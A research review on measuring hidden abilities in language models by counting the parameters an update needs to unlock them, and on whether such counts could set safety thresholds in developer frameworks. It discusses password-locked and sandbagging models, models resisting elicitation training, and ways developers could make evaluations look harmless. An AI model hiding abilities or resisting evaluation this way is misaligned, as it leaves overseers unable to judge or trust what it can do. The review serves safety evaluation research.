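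It seems odd that elicitation needs more parameters per bit than teaching. Running out of storage would explain the teaching threshold, since LoRA can store 2.0 to 3.4 bits per parameter. But elicitation updates underperform while using only a small fraction of that capacity, so lack of storage can't be the reason. Perhaps a very small update often lacks a direction that brings out the ability, or training fails to find the right values, as when RL did worse than Bayesian optimisation in the same two-parameter spaces. Donoway and colleagues leave the cause open. Elicitation can still succeed with a smaller update than teaching because its total EDL is much lower.

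An evaluator could estimate EDL from one SFT run and use these thresholds to choose the range of a sweep. The thresholds would be a poor guide for RL, which needs far fewer trained parameters.

### Guarantees from compressed updates

Aghajanyan and colleagues used intrinsic dimension as a rough description length to put an upper limit on how much a model could have memorised. An exact description length in bits can be used to guarantee a minimum score on new problems.

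The basic argument has four steps:

1. There are at most $2^C$ different updates of $C$ bits.
2. For any one of them, chosen in advance, the chance that its accuracy on $m$ random problems exceeds its true accuracy by more than $\varepsilon$ is at most $e^{-2m\varepsilon^2}$.
3. The chance that this happens for at least one of the $2^C$ updates is therefore at most $2^C e^{-2m\varepsilon^2}$.
4. Setting this equal to a small probability $\delta$ and solving for $\varepsilon$ gives the penalty to subtract from the measured accuracy.

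With an extra term that allows the size $C$ to depend on the training run, the penalty is

$$\varepsilon = \sqrt{\frac{C\ln 2 + 2\ln C + \ln(1/\delta)}{2m}}.$$

For a 208-bit update trained on the 7,500 problems of GSM8K, the penalty at 95% confidence is about 10 percentage points. If the 13-parameter model scored 91% on its training problems with a fixed way of choosing tokens, its true accuracy on similar problems would be at least about 81%. A test set gives a more precise estimate, but this guarantee doesn't require one. For updates with millions of parameters, the penalty is usually too large for the guarantee to be useful.

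Zhu and colleagues extended the argument to models that sample their answers, and applied it to Qwen3.5-4B in four subjects. They distilled each TinyLoRA update, rounded each of its 3,984 numbers (16 for each of 249 matrices) to one of five values, and compressed the result with a code that uses fewer bits for common values. In programming and general knowledge, over 80% of the numbers rounded to the same value near zero, so each number took less than 1 bit on average.

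The sizes below include 80 bits to specify the five values and 4 bits to record which of ten rounding schemes the researchers chose. The last column uses their full formula, which adds small allowances for sampled answers and for measuring accuracy on only 4,096 of the training problems.

| Subject | Training problems | Size of update (bits) | Penalty (points) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Maths | 456,285 | 7,726 | 10.9 |
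| Programming | 504,885 | 3,426 | 7.7 |
| General knowledge | 438,908 | 3,710 | 8.3 |
| Database queries | 2,544,390 | 7,987 | 6.0 |

The database update was the largest but had the smallest penalty because it had by far the most training problems. After subtracting the penalties, the guaranteed accuracies were still 9 to 51 points higher than the original model's measured accuracy, which is strong for a model with 4 billion parameters. A rank-1 LoRA update to the same model gave no useful guarantee, however coarsely the researchers rounded it.

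Guarantees for much smaller updates can require much less data. By the basic formula, an 80-bit update needs about 3,000 examples for a penalty similar to the one in maths. Lamb and colleagues used a tighter formula and obtained useful guarantees for safety judges even with small datasets. Across five judge models and four benchmarks, the strength of the guarantee depended more on the update's complexity than on the original model's size.

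These guarantees apply only to new problems drawn from the same source as the training problems. They also don't show whether training elicited a capability the model already had or taught it a new one. Zhu and colleagues conclude that their training gave the model new capabilities, but the guarantee shows only that the improvement carries over to such problems. An update of 7,726 bits is far too small to store answers to 456,285 maths problems, but it could contain a short rule that the model didn't know.

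Finally, the formula measures only the size of the finished update, not the work needed to find it. Zhu and colleagues needed a much larger LoRA update, trained by RL, to guide the small one. Anyone who had the resulting kilobyte could unlock the model at once, but without it they would have to repeat the search.

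## Checking that training revealed the ability and did not teach it

A 13-parameter update is too small to store much mathematics, but a low count isn't enough to determine what the update unlocked. The update may only have corrected the format of the answers, or led the model to produce test solutions it had memorised. The frozen network may also be so flexible that the same update would have worked without pretraining. An evaluator can check for each of these with extra runs, and test the whole method on models whose hidden abilities are known in advance.

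### Answer layout, length and guessing

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, tested Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500 with and without Qwen's official chat template, the fixed markers that separate a question from its answer. The template sharply lowered the score of this base model, which had not been trained on dialogue in that format. Much of the model's apparent gain from RL only restored the score it already had without the template. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts* describes an irrelevant prompt that improved the same model's result by 19.4% over Qwen's default prompt.

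An evaluator can include prompts that specify the right answer format when searching for the best baseline prompt. A stricter check is to train a second update that learns only the format. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) did this with Qwen2.5-Math-7B in *Spurious Rewards*, though they didn't vary the size of the update. Rewarding answers for their format alone raised the MATH-500 score by 13.8 points, compared with 29.1 points for rewarding correct answers. Format could therefore account for up to 47% of the gain. In a parameter sweep, the evaluator would train a format-only update at each parameter budget and count only the additional gain from the ordinary update.

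Longer answers, like those from Morris and colleagues' larger updates, are harder to control for. One way is to cut off both the trained and untrained models after the same number of tokens and ask each for a final answer immediately. If the trained model does better only when it can write more, the update mainly changed how long it works on a problem. That is still elicitation, but the parameter count is then the number needed to make the model work longer, not to improve its mathematics at each step.

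Another weakness of multiple-choice tests is that a model can learn to guess well. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed texts about hazardous biology from their models' training data, then tested the models on a four-choice benchmark. Always picking the longest answer on that benchmark scores 46%, compared with 25% for random guessing. So they dropped every question that three other language models could answer from the choices alone, which left 868. They also made a version with 1,076 questions in which the model never sees the choices together. In this version, they scored each answer separately by the probability the model assigned to its text, corrected for length.

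The two versions of the test sometimes gave different results. Optimised changes to the activations raised the filtered models' multiple-choice scores by a surprising amount, but didn't help when the researchers scored each answer separately. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that the changes had improved the models' guessing. Fine-tuning on documents that deliberately misstated the biology also often raised the filtered models' scores, and it is hard to attribute that gain to newly learned facts. An evaluator who used only the multiple-choice scores could have mistaken either gain for evidence of hidden knowledge.

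### Exposure to the test

An update can also raise a score by bringing back memorised solutions. Wu and colleagues tested for memorisation by giving models only the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the missing 40% exactly for 54.6% of the problems and answered 53.6% correctly. The figures for Llama3.1-8B were 3.8% and 2.4%. On LiveMathBench, a set of newer problems, Qwen's figures fell to 0% and 2%.

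The ordinary Qwen2.5-7B had memorised less. It completed 21.2% of the MATH-500 problems, but only 0.4% of those in Minerva Math, a set of 272 university-level science and maths questions. Morris and colleagues used both benchmarks, so their scores allow a rough check of whether memorisation lowered their counts:

| Model and trained parameters | Gap recovered, MATH-500 | Gap recovered, Minerva Math |
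|---|---:|---:|
| Qwen2.5-3B, 16 | 64% | 11% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, 63 | 65% | 12% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, 252 | 81% | 74% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, 13 | 74% | 11% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, 49 | 71% | 7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, 196 | 88% | 88% |

In both models, the smallest updates recovered most of the gap on MATH-500 and almost none of it on Minerva Math, while updates of about 200 parameters did well on both. Memorisation could explain the difference, but the training problems also resembled those in MATH-500 more than those in Minerva Math, and the low Minerva figures each have a standard error of about 25 percentage points. The doubts about the baselines apply here too. Even so, 196 parameters is a safer count than 13 for mathematics the 7B model hasn't seen before.

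Experiments with meaningless rewards raised the same suspicion. Shao and colleagues reported a gain of 21.4 points from random rewards and 24.1 points from rewarding agreement with a wrong answer. A low baseline may explain part of both gains, but a random reward can't teach a model which answers are correct. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on unreliable rewards, Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse under random rewards, and Qwen's gains largely vanished on the newer AIME 2025.

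Shao and colleagues attribute the gains to a detail of GRPO, the RL method they used. GRPO limits how far one update can change a token's probability, typically to 20% in either direction. In an example from Wu and colleagues, a token with a probability of 0.85 has an upper limit of 1.02. Probabilities can't exceed 1, so the limit doesn't stop this token from rising. A token at 0.5 hits the limit at 0.6. Even random rewards may therefore strengthen whatever the model was already likely to write. For example, Qwen2.5-Math models often reason by writing program code without running it, and the share of answers that did this rose from 65% to over 90%.

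Wu and colleagues think the strengthened behaviour was mostly memory. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) points out that this doesn't explain why a model that had stored the answers scored so low before training. It hypothesizes that the training switches the model from general reasoning to retrieving stored answers. If so, the update did elicit something latent, but an evaluator who wanted to measure mathematical ability would have measured recall.

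To test their explanation, Wu and colleagues generated new arithmetic expressions with 1 to 20 steps. They trained on expressions with five or ten steps, using 700 problems for training and 300 for validation. The answers were often long decimals that the model rarely matched exactly, so the researchers gave partial credit:

$$r = 1 - 0.5\min(|a-b|,\,1) - 0.5\min\!\left(\frac{|a-b|}{|b|+\epsilon},\,1\right),$$

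where $a$ is the model's answer, $b$ is the correct one and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. An answer of 99.5 when the correct one is 100 earns about 0.75. Correct rewards improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B steadily, beyond the best of 16 attempts by the untrained model. Random rewards gave no reliable improvement, and rewarding the opposite of correctness made performance collapse.

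Wu and colleagues conclude that contamination, rather than strong mathematical ability, caused the gains on MATH-500, but their experiment doesn't fully separate the two explanations. The model was also less certain of its next token on the new problems, with typical probabilities near 0.5 on the ten-step ones. By their own account of GRPO, random rewards should do little when the model is that uncertain, whether or not it has seen the problems before.

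Random rewards can raise a model's score even when it hasn't memorised the test problems. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained saved copies of the 7-billion-parameter OLMo-2 on newly generated arithmetic word problems. With random rewards, one copy that started at 13.5% gained an average of 26.8 points over eight runs, four of which ended between 59% and 77.5%. Across twelve copies from the same stage of training, the average change ranged from a loss of 11.8 points to that gain of 26.8.

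Mao and colleagues then also replaced each training question with random tokens, but kept the instruction to solve a maths problem and show the reasoning. A copy that scored 20.5% on real problems before this training scored as much as 68.5% after it. When they removed the instruction too, no recorded score exceeded 23%. Neither the questions nor the rewards contained any mathematics, so the training can't have taught the model arithmetic. They caution that the model may only have learned a more reliable way of writing answers.

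Random rewards could serve as a control in a parameter sweep. Mao and colleagues prove that such rewards carry no information about correctness, provided that nobody uses the correct answers to decide when to stop training or which run to keep. Reporting the best of eight runs breaks this condition only slightly, since the choice conveys at most 3 bits. If a small update works about as well with random rewards as with correct ones, the correct answers contributed little, and the evaluator should check whether the improvement came from a change in the model's answer layout, habits or recall.

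Researchers still disagree about why random rewards improve performance. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) attributes the gains to the model's existing strength and argues that GRPO's limit has too little effect to explain them. It also notes that Qwen's technical report acknowledges possible contamination from the MATH dataset. An evaluator can check whether a parameter count depends on earlier exposure to the problems, without settling this dispute, by repeating the sweep on fresh problems of similar difficulty. Changing the numbers in old problems may be the easiest way to keep the difficulty constant.

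### Untrained and earlier copies

Some abilities are easy to bring out of a transformer that has never learned anything. Zhong and Andreas (2024), in *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers*, froze two-layer networks with random weights and trained only the embeddings at the input and the matrix that turns the final activations into token probabilities. At a width of 1,024, the networks reached 100% accuracy on all four algorithmic tasks:

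| Task | Width 16 | Width 1,024 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Addition with remainder after division by 199 | 1.3% | 100% |
| Finding the value that followed a marker | 7.5% | 100% |
| Adding two ten-digit numbers | 26.6% | 100% |
| Recognising balanced parentheses | 87.3% | 100% |

Zhong and Andreas found that training had moved the activations into a small subspace where the random network already performed the right computation. A wide network has many such subspaces, which explains why the narrow networks did so much worse.

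The parentheses task needed very few trained parameters because its vocabulary has only four tokens. With inputs of up to 60 parentheses, the embeddings and output matrix have about 70,000 parameters, while the frozen layers have about 25 million. An evaluator who found such a small trained fraction in a pretrained model might well conclude that pretraining had supplied the ability.

Frozen random layers are much less useful for memorising facts. Zhong and Andreas also trained networks to memorise random pairings of inputs and outputs. A fully trained network recalled 80.5% of them, but one with frozen random layers recalled only 4.5%. The second network had fewer trained parameters, but it also stored only about a seventh as much per trained parameter. Architecture could therefore plausibly explain an ability to sort, copy or do arithmetic, but it is a weak explanation for knowledge of chemistry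 or history.

Running the same sweep on a copy of the model with random weights tests whether training revealed the ability or taught it, much as Hewitt and Liang used random labels to test probes. If the random copy needs about as many parameters as the pretrained one, pretraining did little to make the ability accessible. This test works with SFT but is almost useless with RL. A random language model outputs gibberish and would almost never get a reward, so the pretrained model would pass however little it had learned about the task in pretraining.

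An earlier copy from the same pretraining run is a harder comparison, because it can already write sentences and attempt the problems. Mao and colleagues found two OLMo-2 copies that both scored 3.5% when prompted with the generated arithmetic problems. After the same RL with correct rewards, the best runs reached 8.5% for one and 55% for the other. The copies had the same architecture and number of parameters, so neither these nor the prompted scores could distinguish them.

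The response to training changed over the course of pretraining:

| Copy of OLMo-2 | Average gain, correct rewards | Average gain, random rewards |
|---|---:|---:|
| After 34 billion tokens | 0.4 points | 0.5 points |
| After 3,896 billion tokens | 79.5 points | 4.3 points |

The later copy started at 2.5%, so almost none of its ability showed before RL. The correct rewards may have been needed to find an ability that was already there, so the small gain from random rewards doesn't prove that the correct rewards taught the copy arithmetic.

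Mao and colleagues also ruled out the training data as the source of the difference between two neighbouring copies. They collected answers in advance, gave them random rewards and trained both copies on the same set. With answers from the later copy, the later copy gained 13.7 points on average and the earlier one gained 2.9. With answers from the earlier copy, the later copy gained 4.5 points and the earlier one gained 0.6. Since both copies received identical training, the cause of the difference in gains was already in their weights.

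None of these experiments counted parameters. The closest equivalent is Aghajanyan and colleagues' finding that RoBERTa needed fewer trained dimensions as pretraining went on. An evaluator could count the parameters needed to unlock an ability in a current model at several checkpoints saved during pretraining. A sharp drop in the count between two checkpoints would suggest that the ability became accessible in that period, and the evaluator could then examine the pretraining data from that period.

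### Models with an ability hidden on purpose

These checks can make elicitation more or less plausible, but an ordinary model has no answer key. Password-locked models do. Greenblatt and colleagues built theirs in four steps:

1. Fine-tune a capable model until it does the task well.
2. Fine-tune a much weaker model to imitate it, so that the weaker one attempts every problem but often fails.
3. Collect both models' answers to the same problems, and add a password to the prompts that go with the good answers.
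4. Train the capable model to reproduce the good answers when the password is present and the weak ones otherwise.

For programming, the capable model had 7 billion parameters and the weak one had 1 billion. The password was an ordinary instruction to read the problem carefully. The researchers inserted a wrong password in 80% of the examples with weak answers, so the model had to recognise the right one.

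Greenblatt and colleagues then tried to recover the ability without the password. For programming, maths and written criticism of code, a single good demonstration was often enough, and 512 did little better than four. MMLU, a multiple-choice test of school and university subjects, needed a few hundred. They suggest this is because a single-letter answer gives the model less information than a full written solution and is easier to memorise.

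Two other results are strong evidence that the training didn't teach the ability. Training on demonstrations from one subject often unlocked the ability in other subjects, even when each subject had its own password. Fine-tuning on the weak model's poor answers raised accuracy slightly on two of the four tasks. Poor answers are unlikely to have taught the model to do better, so this training probably just disrupted the password lock.

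RL was less reliable because it depends on the locked model sometimes succeeding. It recovered most of the ability in programming but did worse in maths, where the weak model's answers were so bad that there was little to reward. When the researchers locked a model to produce random tokens, RL had no successes to reinforce, although the model still had the ability. An evaluator who tested such a model with RL alone would record a failure at every parameter budget and might wrongly conclude that the model lacked the ability.

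Hofstätter and colleagues made the lock harder to remove by adding circuit-breaking, which also changes the activations when the password is absent. On multiple-choice questions, prompting recovered the hidden ability from models with and without circuit-breaking, but steering failed. In programming, only fine-tuning unlocked the circuit-broken model. They recommend fine-tuning whenever possible, and found signs that combining methods helps. Steering failed because of the method used, since reference-grafting later succeeded on password-locked models.

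Abilities locked this way are probably easier to recover than naturally latent ones. Greenblatt and colleagues point out that a locked model may follow one simple rule, whereas a naturally latent ability may stay hidden for reasons that depend on context in complicated ways. They had also trained the model to do the task well just before hiding the ability, which may have made it unusually easy to recover.

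One experiment tested part of this concern in small transformers that apply a series of simple functions to four digits. Some models learned the task first and were locked later through fine-tuning, while others learned with the lock from the beginning. Models locked from the beginning needed two to four times as many examples to unlock, though still only a small number. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) similarly warns that password-locked models may be easier to unlock than models that underperform because of their own goals or reasoning.

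A naturally latent ability may not be locked. In the image generators that Park and colleagues studied, the ability to combine size and colour appeared before the ordinary prompt could trigger it. Further training had to build a connection between the prompt and the ability, not remove a rule that blocked it. A low parameter count on a password-locked model would therefore show that the method can find a hidden ability, but a naturally latent ability would probably need more parameters.

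### Models that lack the knowledge

Checking whether the method reports false discoveries also requires models that truly lack the knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues came close to producing such models. They trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens. Their stronger filter discarded every document with at least two terms from a list related to hazardous biology, between 8% and 9% of the documents. The resulting models did about as well on general tests as a model trained on unfiltered data, but scored at chance on the biology questions when the researchers scored each answer separately.

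The filtered models were then fine-tuned on relevant scientific text to restore the knowledge, but their scores were still low after 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens. Fine-tuning usually needs only a few hundred steps to undo safeguards that developers add after pretraining. The contrast with password-locked models is even larger, though a worked solution is more direct training than a scientific paper.

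The most useful control for elicitation was fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text. This quickly restored hazardous biology knowledge in models with circuit-breaking, which hides knowledge learned in pretraining, but had no effect on the filtered models. General encyclopedia text is a poor source of specialist biology, so a large recovery after training on it is good evidence that the knowledge was already in the weights. An evaluator could run the same test on any model by training small updates on text that doesn't contain the answers.

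The filtered models lacked facts more than skills. When O'Brien and colleagues included a passage with the answer in the prompt, the filtered models could use it well. They are therefore a good control for claims about hidden knowledge, but not for claims about reasoning, because a keyword filter can't easily remove reasoning ability. Filtering also leaves related biology in the training data, so even when testing for hidden knowledge, the evaluator can't assume that the model starts with no relevant knowledge.

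Neither experiment varied the number of trained parameters. Greenblatt and colleagues varied the number of demonstrations. O'Brien and colleagues tracked the models over training steps, and averaged two runs of full fine-tuning with two runs of LoRA. The results show that restoring hidden knowledge takes far less training than teaching missing knowledge, but not that it takes fewer parameters. *Bits That Count* comes closer to testing this because it compared the same task before and after teaching the model a skill the task required, but it mainly measured information rather than parameters.

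The missing experiment would be straightforward because O'Brien and colleagues have released their models. An evaluator could password-lock the unfiltered model, then run the same sweep on it and on a filtered model, using identical questions and training data. The locked model should recover most of the gap at a small budget, while the filtered model should improve only as the budget and the amount of relevant data grow. If a few dozen parameters raised both scores equally, the update would have improved answer formatting or guessing, and a low parameter count on an ordinary model would be poor evidence of hidden knowledge.

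## Whether the cost of unlocking should set safety thresholds

Even if an evaluator is confident that a small update revealed an ability and did not teach it, a developer or regulator must still decide how to respond. The simplest rule would set a threshold, requiring the developer to add safeguards before release if training fewer than, say, 1,000 parameters brings a model up to a dangerous level of skill. Leading developers already use capability thresholds, but they define them by what a model could do or help someone do.

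### How developers and regulators handle elicitation now

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks from the company's models, which include Claude. One of its thresholds covers models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make and use chemical or biological weapons. The current version, in effect since July 2026, has no clause on how hard evaluators must try to bring out a model's abilities. It commits Anthropic to publishing a risk report every three to six months, with evidence about what its models can do.

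Earlier versions of Anthropic's policy were more specific. Until October 2024, the policy called for spending 1% of compute on elicitation. Anthropic replaced that figure with a general requirement to match the efforts expected of potential adversaries, because it had found that specific methods may become outdated as research advances. The version in force in 2025, which METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) quotes, required researchers to assume that attackers might steal the weights or get past the model's safety training. Researchers also had to consider what a realistic attacker could gain from fine-tuning, expert prompting and scaffolding, which is software that lets a model use tools and work in steps.

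OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) calls for tests that approximate everything an attacker could extract from a model. Evaluators use the highest-capability settings, the best available scaffolding and a version of the model that almost never refuses. They also fine-tune the model if the company plans to release its weights. OpenAI treats any one round of elicitation as a lower bound on capability, since techniques keep improving. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026), which explains how the company meets new laws, repeats this principle. In announcing it, OpenAI (2026) said the Preparedness Framework remains the foundation of its approach.

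Fortune (2025) reported that Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, criticised the Preparedness Framework because it no longer requires safety tests of fine-tuned models. Under the framework, if OpenAI has judged a model to be below its "High" threshold, fine-tuned versions of that model ordinarily need no extra safety measures unless there is reason to expect a significant gain in capability. Parameter sweeps are directly relevant to that exception because they show how large a gain even a tiny update can produce.

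Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) mentions scaffolding, computing time and "other augmentations" in its main passage on evaluation, but not fine-tuning. It says evaluations should be conservative because other actors may put much more effort into elicitation than the company does. Google DeepMind also sets alert thresholds to flag models that might reach a critical capability level before their next full assessment. If a flagged model turns out to be far from that level, the company may move the alert threshold.

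The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI gives companies a way to show they comply with the EU AI Act. The European Commission says the code's safety chapter concerns only the small number of companies with the most advanced models. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the Commission would begin enforcing the underlying rules on August 2, 2026.

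The passages METR quotes from the code require state-of-the-art elicitation that minimises the risk of underestimating a model, and they list fine-tuning as a possible technique. Companies must define their risk tiers by capability but may add "other suitable metrics". A parameter count could probably be one of these metrics but not replace capability.

METR found commitments on elicitation in seven of the twelve company policies it compared. According to METR, evaluators fine-tune a model to stop it from refusing and to make it better at the task. Some policies also refer to an attacker's resources. Under Microsoft's policy, evaluators should extrapolate from the resources they used to those the relevant attackers would have. Under Meta's, evaluators may consider monetary costs and access to compute, restricted materials and laboratories.

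None of these provisions on elicitation uses a parameter count. They concern how well a model performs after a serious effort to elicit a capability, whereas a sweep measures how small an update is enough to unlock it.

OpenAI's worst-case fine-tuning of its open-weight model in 2025 shows the same difference. The company trained the model towards dangerous abilities to estimate what others might achieve with the published weights. *Exploration Hacking* (Jang, Falck and colleagues, 2026) cites this work, by Wallace and colleagues, as an example of using RL to estimate risks before release, and simulates its agentic biosecurity set-up. A worst-case run estimates the ceiling of a parameter sweep, but it doesn't show whether a much smaller update would have done almost as well.

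### What a count could add

A threshold based on prompted scores can miss a dangerous ability. *Bits That Count* argues that a model with dangerous knowledge that no prompt has yet elicited poses a very different risk from a model without that knowledge. It suggests that measuring information could help improve safety evaluations and identify which abilities are easy to unlock in deployed models. These uses are more modest than setting a threshold, and the paper measures bits rather than parameters, but the same reasoning supports counting parameters.

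Counting the parameters needed to reach a dangerous score on a task might also give earlier warning than the model's prompted score. During pretraining, the prompted score could stay near zero while the count fell from a million to a thousand. Some indirect evidence supports this. RoBERTa needed fewer trained dimensions as its pretraining went on, and two copies of OLMo-2 with the same prompted score improved by very different amounts after the same RL. But the warning would be useful only if the count fell well before the prompted score rose, and these experiments don't show that for any dangerous ability.

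Repeated counts could also track progress in elicitation. Anthropic's 2025 policy, as METR quotes it, called for a new comprehensive assessment once six months' worth of improvements in fine-tuning and other elicitation methods had accumulated. Anthropic used calendar time because it had no metric for the effect of those improvements. Rerunning a sweep on the same model with newer methods would provide a rough metric. If the number of parameters needed fell from 10,000 to 100, people would have become much better at unlocking that capability.

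For either purpose, the target has to be a fixed score that evaluators consider dangerous, not a share of the gap between the prompted and fully fine-tuned scores. Suppose an early checkpoint scores 10% when prompted and 12% after full fine-tuning. A handful of parameters might recover 90% of that gap, but the model would still score only 11.8%. With a fixed target, there is no count until full fine-tuning can reach the target, so the warning can begin only when a determined attacker with the weights could already succeed.

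The argument most relevant to safety is that people with few resources may be able to unlock abilities that take little to unlock. Donoway and colleagues add that if a few examples or a small change to the weights can unlock a broad ability, compute may be the main remaining barrier. That is a good reason to worry about latent abilities, but a parameter count does not measure compute.

### What an attacker pays for

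An attacker needs data, computing hardware and enough skill to run the training, but how much of each they need depends only loosely on the number of parameters trained. Even if RL adjusts only four parameters, the computer has to run the whole model to write each answer, then work backwards through billions of weights to calculate how to change those four.

Kulkarni and colleagues compared RL with Bayesian optimisation, training at most four parameters with each. The median RL run generated about 101,000 answers. When Bayesian optimisation trained directly on greedy decoding, it passed RL's final greedy score after about 2,000 answers, on average over four families of models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. It also needed no backward pass, so each answer took at most about a quarter as much computation. If the answers were equally long, Bayesian optimisation reached the same score with about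 200 times less computation than RL, although both methods trained the same number of parameters.

RL ended only about 1 point above the original models, and Bayesian optimisation only 1.6 to 2.6 points above them. The comparison is therefore better evidence of how widely the cost of unlocking can vary than of the cost of unlocking a useful ability.

The two methods also differed in the hardware they needed. On a graphics card with 24 GB of memory, RL could not fit even four answers at a time for three of the four model architectures, while Bayesian optimisation could process between 10 and 71 at once on all four. Someone with one such card could therefore have used Bayesian optimisation, but not RL, on most of these models.

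Data can be the largest expense. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* points out that human demonstrations are expensive, and that a person might spend a week constructing an action that a model generates in five minutes. Demonstrations of a dangerous task would be even harder to get, and an attacker who could write them might not need the model.

But an attacker may need only a few demonstrations, and they may not have to be dangerous. Password-locked models often recovered their hidden capabilities after training on a single example, and training on one subject often unlocked others. Reinforcement learning doesn't need demonstrations, but it does need a way to check answers. A program can test whether a software attack works, while checking a laboratory procedure may require someone to carry it out. Two capabilities with the same parameter count, one in cybersecurity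 and one in biology, could therefore take very different amounts of work to unlock.

These costs fall mainly on the first person to succeed, because others can copy the finished update. The 13-parameter update takes up 26 bytes. A rank-1 LoRA for Llama-3-8B has about 200,000 times as many parameters, but in a 16-bit format it takes up about 5 megabytes, roughly the size of a photograph. Both are easy to share online, so the parameter count makes little practical difference to sharing either.

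A defender of parameter counts could reasonably reply that the count is meant as a sign of latent ability, not as a measure of the resources needed to unlock it. An ability that a few dozen parameters can bring out is probably already in the weights, and there may well be an undiscovered way to unlock it with few resources. In that case, the count is a reason to look for the method that needs the fewest resources, and the threshold should depend on what that search finds.

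Whether unlocking is cheap depends on the attacker. Anthropic has one threshold for help to people with basic technical training and another for help to well-resourced teams, giving the example of a programme with millions of dollars and support from recent PhDs. Having to generate 101,000 answers with an 8-billion-parameter model might stop some people in the first group but would hardly slow down the second.

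### Why a high count cannot clear a model

A count also depends on the optimiser and the directions that training may use, so a regulator who set a threshold would have to prescribe a method, and attackers could use a better one. A prescribed method would still be useful for comparing checkpoints of the same model, since its flaws would affect every measurement in roughly the same way. However, Anthropic's decision to drop its 1% rule suggests that such details go out of date quickly. The method would need regular replacement, and counts made before and after each change would not be comparable.

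A more basic problem is that the sweep provides the wrong kind of bound. Redwood Research defines a capability evaluation as one that sets an upper limit on how badly a model could score on some measure of risk in a particular deployment. To clear a model by this standard, a developer would have to show that the ability can't be unlocked with few parameters. A sweep shows only that one method unlocks it with a certain number of parameters. OpenAI's principle that elicitation gives a lower bound on capability reflects the same limitation.

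A low parameter count can help establish that a model has an ability, but a high one can't rule it out. Some current tests have the opposite limitation. OpenAI notes that some evaluations can help rule out that a model has reached a capability threshold but can't establish that it has. For example, a model that fails an easy test of background knowledge probably can't do a harder task that requires that knowledge, but a model that passes may still be unable to do the task.

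A developer who needs reassurance is better off with worst-case fine-tuning. Jang and colleagues write that if dangerous capabilities don't surface even after RL, the developer can make a stronger case that the model is safe. That result still wouldn't prove safety. Redwood Research warns that models may do best with strategies that no human would demonstrate. In RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, AI agents called the scoring function about eight times as often as human experts did. Training a model to copy the experts could therefore hide what it can do with its own strategies. A model might also resist the training, which would raise the number of parameters needed to unlock a capability without removing the capability.

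Several of the studies described earlier suggest that larger models need fewer trained parameters. If this trend continues, a fixed threshold would eventually flag almost every frontier model on almost every task where fine-tuning can reach the target, so it would no longer distinguish between models.

A threshold that flags larger models more often may still be working correctly, because those models really would be easier to unlock. Evaluators could partly test this by running the same sweep on harmless tasks of similar difficulty. If the parameter counts for harmless and dangerous tasks fall at similar rates as models grow, the larger models are probably easier to adapt in general. If the dangerous count falls faster, the cause may be more specific, such as relevant texts in the pretraining data. The comparison would help explain a low count, but it should not exempt the model from the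 threshold, since an attacker benefits in either case.

Developers would also have an incentive to make the count look high. The easiest way would be to search badly. A developer who reported only RL results where Bayesian optimisation works better would make the model look harder to unlock, even if the reported results were accurate. A developer could also train a model so that the prescribed method fails while others still work. Circuit-breaking had this effect in programming, where only fine-tuning still worked.

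Outside evaluators could make this harder by choosing the methods, random directions and questions only after the developer hands over the model. They would also have to distinguish tricks from real improvements. Filtering dangerous material out of the pretraining data raises the count because the model lacks the knowledge, and a safety rule should encourage that. Such filtering should also make large updates and ordinary fine-tuning less effective. If only the smallest updates fail, the developer has probably trained the model specifically to raise the count.

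### People, inputs and access to the weights

Redwood Research distinguishes two purposes of elicitation that require different evidence. Human-bounding elicitation estimates the most that a person could achieve by modifying or using the model. Generalization-bounding elicitation estimates how dangerously the model might behave if something it encounters in deployment unlocks behaviour that nobody trained it to show.

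To bound what attackers could do, a developer hires a red team to stand in for them. The developer must then judge whether the red team has at least as much labour and skill as the attackers would. Redwood Research gives the example of 100 full-time contractors, who would probably outnumber the relevant lone-wolf terrorists and be more skilled. The parameter count matters little in this comparison, because attackers with the weights can train as many parameters as their resources allow and have no reason to prefer 13 to 13 million.

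The count may be more relevant to bounding what the model could do in deployment. If a tiny change to the weights is enough to produce a dangerous behaviour, an unusual input might be enough as well. In a password-locked model, for example, a short phrase restores the full ability. Redwood Research makes a related argument about training, which it presents only as plausible. If little information distinguishes the evaluation from a deployment in which the model would perform well, a few training examples may be enough to make it perform well in the evaluation too.

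The size of an update that unlocks an ability can't rule out a prompt that does the same. If a model has a vocabulary of about 130,000 tokens, each token in a prompt can carry up to 17 bits, so 13 tokens can carry more information than the 208 bits of the 13-parameter update. This doesn't prove that such a prompt exists, and a search for one may fail. But a developer shouldn't assume that an ability is safely out of reach just because users can't change the weights.

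The relevant test also depends on what access people have. Someone using an ordinary chat interface can only vary the input and the tools around the model, so evaluators should concentrate on prompts and scaffolding. If the company sells fine-tuning through an interface, it decides how many parameters customers can train, and it can inspect their data and stop a suspicious run. A sweep is directly useful there because it shows which abilities the permitted updates could unlock. However, lowering the limit on trainable parameters would be a weak safeguard, since the TinyLoRA experiments show that very small updates can be effective. OpenAI treats enabling fine-tuning or releasing weights as a significant change that can require a new assessment.

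Open weights remove these controls, and the release can't be undone. Redwood Research argues that no developer's red team can represent the entire machine-learning research community, whose methods keep improving. If a model stays on secure servers, the developer can rerun the evaluation when a better method appears and respond to the result, but after an open release it can no longer restrict access. Deciding whether to release weights therefore requires a forecast of future methods and a margin for error, which today's parameter count doesn't provide.

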